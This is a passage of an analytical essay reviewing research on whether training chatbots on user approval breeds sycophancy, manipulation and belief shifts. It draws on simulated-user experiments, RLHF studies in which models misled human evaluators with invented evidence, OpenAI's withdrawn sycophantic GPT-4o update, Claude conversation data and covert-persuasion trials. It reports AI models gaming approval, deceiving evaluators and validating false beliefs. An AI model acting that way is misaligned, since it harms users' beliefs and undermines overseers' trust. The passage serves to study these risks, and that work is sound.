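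Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion needs only a small minority of users to give feedback that can be gamed. They expect such a minority because people like to have their opinions confirmed, rate answers before the consequences appear, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. Some users may also reward bad behaviour on purpose. They argue convincingly that such feedback exists, but they don't establish how common it is or whether other parts of training would outweigh it. They claim only that manipulation can emerge in real use, because it emerged reliably in their simulated scenarios.

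The evidence that longer horizons increase harm is weaker than the theory would suggest. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps, harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The researchers blame unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but their experiment provides no evidence that a chatbot learns to influence people gradually over many conversations.

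All the harm was in what the chatbot wrote or what a simulated user did, and it was judged mostly by another model, GPT-4o-mini. No real person's beliefs could be affected. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly training on real users would have been very expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They point instead to an experiment that used human evaluators.

### Human evaluators and a disputed result

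That experiment is from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a preference model. The researchers trained one model with 7 billion weights to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 people with experience in reading tasks and 10 students with programming experience to judge 250 problems of each kind.

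Evaluators had three minutes per reading question to decide which of two answers was correct, with access to the passage and the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table compares evaluators' judgements before and after the models' training. The last two columns cover only problems that the models got wrong both times.

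| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but after training the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' output as on that of the original models, so carelessness does not explain their errors. Unlike the simulations, this experiment measured what real people believed after reading an answer, though only on questions of fact and only minutes later.

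Wen and colleagues' result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the original code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. In 86 to 88% of cases, the model did not receive enough of the passage to work out the answer. The reward model received none of it, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper does not mention it.

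Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a general preference model, using full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown that the evaluators' errors would disappear. But the simulated-user experiment now has weaker evidence from real people than it originally cited. Micah Carroll worked on both that experiment and the critique.

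The dispute also suggests that approval training is most likely to mislead when a model cannot learn to give correct answers. The model learned to persuade in the flawed reading task, where it had no way to learn to be right. In the repaired task, correct answers were possible and were rewarded as such, so accuracy earned more reward than persuasion. Many political questions may be closer to the flawed task, because users often cannot check the answer and disagree about what a good one would be. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

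Chandna and colleagues stress that paid annotators differ from users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. It can learn about a user from the conversation and perhaps from stored memories. The critics accept that training on user feedback has already misled people in deployed products.

### Simulated voters and real hearts

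In a follow-up, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to persuade an audience instead of agreeing with one person. The models wrote campaign statements, sales pitches and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personas chose between two versions, and training reinforced the majority's choice.

In the election task, the best-performing version of Llama won 54.9% of contests against the original model. The share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to 25.0%. Across all tasks, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training. Human participants preferred the trained model's sales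 pitches 56.2% of the time, so some of what appealed to simulated customers also appealed to people. El and Zou did not test the campaign statements on human participants.

Two studies from late 2026 question how much of an assistant's agreeableness comes from training on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked models through every stage of fully open training pipelines and traced sycophancy mainly to pre-training and to imitation of example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting earlier findings. One team found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, but a repeat of the test on OpenAI's models did not find it. Collections of human preferences do, however, reward answers that affirm the user. The results in the political setting fit a mixed explanation, since agreement was common before approval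 training and increased with it. If that explanation is right, removing user ratings from training would reduce the pressure towards agreement but would not remove the tendency to agree that was already present.

Meta's experiment with heart emojis is the best comparison with real feedback on a larger model. Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and when they gave predicted hearts the most weight, its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, because users often gave hearts to friendly farewells. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

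This is much milder than what the simulated users produced, and closer to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The separate rewards for helpfulness and safety may have prevented worse behavior, but Han and colleagues' model of hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so that part of the reward did little to discourage pleasant falsehoods. They looked for changes in behavior by reading samples and measuring positive tone, and they acknowledge that this could miss subtler changes. Both checks could have missed harmful advice to 2% of users, or a slight slant in answers to political questions.

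## What user approval has rewarded in deployed assistants

Researchers instruct simulated users what to like, so only real products can show what people reward. Companies hold most of the evidence from those products and choose what to publish. Enough has become public since 2023 to test the argument's first two premises, which are that developers train or select assistants on user reactions and that those reactions depend on what users believe.

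### Rewards for longer chats and for hearts

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used those chats to make the bots more engaging. The company counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, if the user didn't press the button that requests a different reply, or if both were true. A small reward model learned to predict this from 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

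The chatbot's weights stayed the same, but choosing among its candidate replies is enough to change what people read. Suppose a quarter of the candidates flatter the user and the reward model always scores those highest. A single random reply would be flattering 25% of the time, while the highest-scoring of four would be flattering about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with no reward model in an A/B test that lasted 30 days.

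| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so a company's choice of which reaction to reward matters. The researchers measured how much people used the bots, but not the content of the favoured replies. Their results support premise 1 but leave premise 2 open.

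When Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis from users, putting too much weight on hearts made it say goodbye too often. With a third of that weight, Han and colleagues still gained 9.7% more hearts, lost only 4% in helpfulness and saw no repetitive farewells. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, whereas Chai's users had rewarded replies that kept them talking.

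Users also rarely reacted well to refusals, so the heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Removing such examples from its training data hardly helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. The predictor did track popularity closely: across ten versions of the assistant, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Han and colleagues suggest using it, alongside checks for qualities such as factual accuracy, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. A developer could then select versions for user approval before any user had tried them.

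### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of approval training is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

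The combined model generally did well on automatic tests, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impressions. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

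OpenAI rolled out the new model on 24 and 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of the 27th. On the 28th it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned each day or week was by then an important measure at OpenAI. This is the most direct evidence so far that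 return visits helped decide which version of a general-purpose assistant a company released.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

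The two accounts also differ on the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI itself wrote more cautiously that each of the combined changes may have contributed. Its account doesn't compare HH with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward mattered. The A/B test shows more clearly that users' reactions favoured HH over the alternatives, whatever made it sycophantic.

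This case fits premise 5 poorly, because people could see the problem in individual conversations. Testers noticed it before the release, and users did within days. GG, the version OpenAI restored, is a better example of a change that escapes notice. It dated from late March and had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hundreds of millions of people continued to use it. If a company compares each version only with the one before, small changes can add up to a change that users would have rejected if it had come all at once.

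Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The harm can be severe, but these cases don't establish how much of it came from training on approval, since vulnerable people may also seek out long conversations with a chatbot.

### Distorted beliefs in Claude.ai conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) estimated how often Anthropic's assistant, Claude, endorsed false beliefs in 1.5 million conversations with consumers between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

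They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals all this, so they mostly measured the potential for it. Reality distortion potential, the category closest to a belief shift, has three levels above zero:

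- Mild cases include sycophancy or a failure to correct a small factual error, such as a wrong statistic.
- In moderate cases the assistant validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged, or gives biased information.
- Severe cases are those in which it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

The other two categories cover users who hand over moral judgements to the assistant and users who let it make or script personal decisions.

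One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest. Its grades fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of the cases checked. It rated reality distortion potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot, and at that volume there would be 76,000 such conversations a day.

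The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one of the three categories, compared with about 5% for both society and culture and health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

Claude most often enthusiastically confirmed a falsehood the user already suspected, such as a plot by relatives and intelligence agencies, and seldom invented one. Less often, it gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so most of these conversations escalated. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, sometimes followed by actions such as ending a relationship. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

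A reader who commented on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the researchers' own summary, suspected that rates this low might consist largely of false alarms. A small error rate would be enough to cause this. If the grader wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe flags in the 1.5 million conversations would be false alarms. Agreement within one level doesn't rule out such an error rate. The 0.076% figure is therefore better evidence that severe cases are rare than of their exact frequency.

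### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subjects.

Users who showed signs of adopting a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average. Those who showed signs of acting against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, gave far fewer. Users therefore seem to rate a response well when they come to believe its error and poorly when they discover it.

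Part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. The signs of an adopted belief included grateful messages such as "you've opened my eyes", and someone who writes that is already likely to click thumbs-up. The signs of a regretted action included complaints, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The broader comparison is less circular, though the grader may still have counted a user's ready acceptance as evidence of a problem. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. A firmer test would have the same people rate both kinds of answer.

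The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause. A feedback loop, in which approval makes the assistant more agreeable and users then approve more, would produce such a rise, but so would several other processes. Personal subjects became more common, although the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The model also made fewer simple mistakes, which may have reduced the number of ratings left as complaints and made emotional conversations a larger part of the sample. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and new models alone would have caused a more sudden jump.

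They also tested whether a preference model rates answers the way users do. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering answer, for example by asking for a verdict on a partner's character, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then took increasingly large samples of these answers and picked the one the preference model scored highest in each, to imitate increasingly strong training.

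The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the sample size grew. It would have risen if the preference model had favoured such answers and fallen if it had penalised them. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It did not reproduce the pattern in the raw thumbs data, but it didn't correct the assistant's existing habits either. The grader was noisy and sometimes let the same advice pass because it ended with a phrase like "but you know best", so the test could have missed a small effect.

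### Experiments that vary how agreeable a chatbot is

Random assignment removes the main weakness of the Claude data, which is that people who want validation may both ask for it and rate it highly. Lee's Korean essay *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") describes an experiment in which the psychology researchers Hall and Hart randomly assigned 438 participants to discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

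People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The learning was self-reported, so the experiment doesn't show that they understood their problem better. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought. A company that selected chatbots for return visits would probably drop the challenging one, even though its users felt they had learned more.

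In a study published in *Science*, chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The study's lead author, Myra Cheng, told reporters that people "really trust and prefer" sycophantic chatbots, as quoted in The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026).

Companies learn much less from conversation length. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot, a default one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants rated the objective chatbot lower on respect than the other three, and rated the default one about the same as the sycophantic ones. But they exchanged about as many messages with each, from an average of 3.28 with the most sycophantic to 3.57 with the objective one. The odds of people becoming less confident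 in their opinion were also about five times as high with the objective chatbot as with the default one, though the confidence interval was wide (1.9 to 13.6) and the overall test for confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes. If the effect is real, an assistant that gives people reason to doubt themselves may lose approval for it.

Users' approval of a warm tone can also make an assistant agree with them more. Heart reactions from users made Meta's chatbot warmer, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* that training models to sound warm made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. Users who reward only friendliness could therefore get an assistant that confirms their mistakes, which could begin an incidental shift in what they believe.

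*Designed to Agree* cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished that AI did better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. These people may want this in general and still dislike being corrected about a particular quarrel, and a thumbs-up records only their reaction to that one response.

### Which way approval pushes

The products and experiments indicate that user approval pushes assistants towards warmth, validation and agreement. It is less certain how strong this push is, because other parts of training oppose it and users object when flattery becomes blatant. None of this evidence shows approval favouring a particular political side. Most of it concerns relationships, personal grievances and everyday advice. The false beliefs that Claude confirmed usually came from the users.

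User ratings could still push an assistant's answers toward one political side if it can't tell what each user thinks. The answer that suits the largest group of raters then scores best, as in the earlier example of rent control. People who leave ratings may also differ politically from those who don't. If the assistant can infer each user's views, ratings push it less toward one side, because it can score well by agreeing with each user.

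This is solid evidence for one form of premise 2, that people react better to an answer that fits what they already believe. If agreement also changes beliefs, that is enough for the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion also requires the changed belief itself to raise later ratings or return visits. The nearest evidence is that Claude users who adopted false beliefs gave high ratings, but they may have been satisfied with Claude before it influenced them. Testing whether the changed beliefs raised the ratings would require following the same people across many conversations, which Sharma and colleagues did not do.

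### What companies changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation of the failed update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account a few days later, it said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch and to let volunteers try some releases early. By August 2025, OpenAI was adding break reminders to long sessions and working on new behaviour for personal dilemmas, so that ChatGPT would help a user think through a breakup instead of recommending one.

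GPT-5, which became the default that month, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goal, set out in an accompanying memo, was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users after adding safeguards against sycophancy.

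Companies still used user reactions to develop assistants in 2026, as the accounts of Meta's social chatbots and Cursor's coding model show. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January that human feedback, including choices by paid raters, still plays a central role in training, although developers now add examples generated from written principles. Assistants still abandon correct answers when users object. Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) describes a November report by UNESCO and University College London, whose researchers disputed correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. When Illingworth tried a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one gave in. Neither test can separate the effect of user ratings from that of the rest of training.

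OpenAI's promise to reward long-term satisfaction could help or make matters worse, depending on how the company measures it. Asking users weeks later whether advice worked out would give them time to discover mistakes, so it would probably catch the message a user regretted sending, but not the conspiracy theory a user still believes. Counting return visits would be easier, but HH did well on that measure. Rewarding return visits would also introduce the longer horizon that created an incentive for the simulated recommenders to change their users.

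## How far everyday use of an assistant moves opinions

Users reward answers that agree with them, but the argument also depends on its third premise, that an assistant's answers change what people believe. An assistant can argue openly for a position, argue for one without telling the user, or lean to one side without anyone planning it. Open argument has large effects in experiments. The other two are closer to everyday use, and their effects are smaller and harder to measure.

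### Open argument

AI systems used to persuade people in text conversations now do so better than skilled humans. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

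Most of the AI's advantage over the experts seems to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The AI also changed behavior, and was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

People may also resist an AI less than they resist another person. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people described an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. The example topic was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might defend a political opinion harder.

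In all these experiments, researchers recruited people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, whereas someone using an assistant at home may never raise the topic. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology, but finds no evidence of it working outside studies.

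### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of conversations that nobody had arranged. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving the voters four weeks to get used to the platform, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

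For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 had the same assistant without those instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of them to talk once, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of UBI. Of those 632, 514 took the survey.

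The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against universal basic income (UBI), at most once per conversation. For example, a UBI supporter who asked about automation might get an ordinary answer that included a brief doubt about UBI. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday conversations touch on related subjects. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

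The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the hidden arguments would move a person from the middle to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation to the 64th. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

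The smaller effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations, and the effect counts as significant because the researchers chose a one-sided test in advance. The interval for the 1-point shift in votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no significant effect and no clear sign of one building up.

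### Few openings and weak arguments

The assistant had far fewer chances to argue than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen UBI mentioned, and 44% had read an argument for the side the assistant was supposed to take.

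Missed openings explain only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who had read such an argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those readers, the effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of two in a tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five must come from other differences, such as the weakness of the arguments. The sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

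Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time of the survey. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. This suggests that the arguments' effect soon faded, although people who discussed money that day may differ from the others. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the open conversation's effect lasted.

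An earlier test on the same platform did measure whether the effect faded. For about a week in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effect on mental health with the assistant, which either argued that the effect is good or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

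The table compares the four estimates, each based on the people who answered the relevant survey. One estimate concerns a different topic, so only the broad pattern is informative: the effect shrank as the researchers left more of the conversation to the user.

| What the assistant did | Whose opinions count | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Argued openly in an assigned conversation about UBI | Everyone assigned to it | 0.36 |
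| Gave a one-sided account in a paid discussion of social media | Everyone assigned to it | 0.17 |
| Slipped arguments about UBI into ordinary use | People who read at least one | 0.07 |
| Slipped arguments about UBI into ordinary use | Everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |

### What users noticed

Participants noticed even these restrained arguments. Compared with the group that had only the unmodified assistant, they were more likely to say that the platform was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). They sent about as many messages during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to use the platform. A company that secretly campaigned against its users' opinions would therefore risk losing some of them, and an A/B test on return visits might lead it to drop that version.

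Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages to which the assistant had replied with a hidden argument and generated a second reply to each under instructions to persuade openly. They then scored both replies with a preference model. The model scored the hidden argument higher in 80% of pairs when the second reply raised UBI, and scored the two about the same when it didn't. Training on this preference model would therefore discourage an unrequested lecture but wouldn't measurably discourage a passing remark.

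### Slanted summaries and writing suggestions

A model's unplanned slant on a subject can appear whenever a user asks about it. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports a Yale-led experiment in which 1,912 Americans read short summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request.

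All of GPT-4o's summaries were accurate, but participants who read them gave slightly more liberal answers to questions about strikes and school curricula than participants who read Wikipedia, averaging 3.57 compared with 3.47 on a five-point scale. Among other participants, who read summaries that GPT-4o had deliberately slanted, a liberal slant shifted the opinions of readers of all political leanings, while a conservative slant mainly shifted those of readers who were already conservative.

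The shift of a tenth of a point in the Yale experiment is about twice what eight weeks of hidden argument produced on another five-point scale. But everyone in the Yale experiment read the text and answered straight afterwards, and the researchers chose obscure events on which few people had an opinion. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, would have expected no effect if the text had been about the September 11 attacks. Wikipedia may also have a slant, so the result shows that the two sources differ but not which is closer to neutral.

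The experiment can't show where GPT-4o's slant came from, and user ratings may have had nothing to do with it. It does support the assumption in the earlier rent control example that emphasizing different accurate facts can leave readers with different opinions.

Writing assistants put their slant into the user's own writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue that social media is either good or bad.

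In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Few people simply accepted whatever the assistant suggested. On average, participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without its help, and a quarter of them used no suggestions.

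The posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, which suggests that its arguments didn't gradually win people over. Jakesch and colleagues think that people may partly infer their opinions from what they write. They deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, with 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supporting the intended side, so the experiment measures what a biased assistant could do and provides little evidence about existing products.

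Most users did not notice the slant, especially if they shared it. Only 10% of users whose opinion the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. An assistant that favors its user's existing opinion may therefore attract less suspicion than the one that argued against UBI.

### When the assistant takes the user's side

The eight-week experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions by secretly telling its assistant to argue with people. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training on user approval, which favours agreement. An agreeable assistant can respond to any opinion a user expresses, and users tend to like the response. But users may learn nothing new from agreement, and those who already hold an extreme opinion cannot become much more extreme.

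*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's agreement affects political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed gun control with an unmodified chatbot, one told to validate their view, or one told to question it. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

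Short conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. People may therefore discount a chatbot that disagrees with them, though the questioning chatbots still moderated participants' views.

The third experiment separated the facts a chatbot presented from its expressions of approval. One-sided facts were the main cause of more extreme attitudes, while approval was the main cause of enjoyment. This matters for training on user ratings because a thumbs-up probably reflects enjoyment. If training could make an assistant warmer without making its facts more one-sided, people might like it more without becoming more extreme. But in the earlier evidence on warmth, friendlier models also validated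 more false beliefs, which suggests that warmth and one-sided facts are hard to separate.

Experiments that tell a chatbot to validate people may also exaggerate what ordinary assistants do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the unmodified models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on political attitudes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, 1,510 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or rating an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a conversation of about three minutes with a chatbot.

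In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The conversation also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82% expected the chatbot to move people's opinions further apart.

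One explanation is that people discount flattery. Someone who expects an assistant to take their side can treat mild support as a sign of doubt and still learn from the objections it mentions. This would protect users from the amount of sycophancy they are used to, but not from an increase they haven't noticed. The experiment fits this account, because a chatbot told to be more sycophantic brought people's opinions together less than the ordinary one did, although it still didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

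The comparison between the two chatbots is more relevant to an argument about training, because developers choose between versions of an assistant. A more agreeable version may leave people closer to their initial opinions than a less agreeable one, even if both are better than no assistant. User approval may favor agreeableness only up to a point, because participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

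Most of these tasks involved economic choices that few people would regard as part of their identity. A chatbot's agreement seems to have a larger effect in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the comparison was with a chatbot designed to avoid sycophancy, so the study doesn't show how people would have felt without any chatbot.

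### The longest test of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, most participants discussed a personal matter, such as a relationship or a career decision, with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A control group had no chatbot.

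People who used the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty didn't grow over the three weeks. Agreement didn't make them less intellectually humble, but it did make them less satisfied with their real social interactions. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

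This counts against the idea that repeated agreement steadily hardens opinions. But the topics were personal advice, the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, and a neutral chatbot may itself have made people more certain. The experiment does not show what months of agreement about immigration or taxes would do.

### The case for and against larger effects in ordinary use

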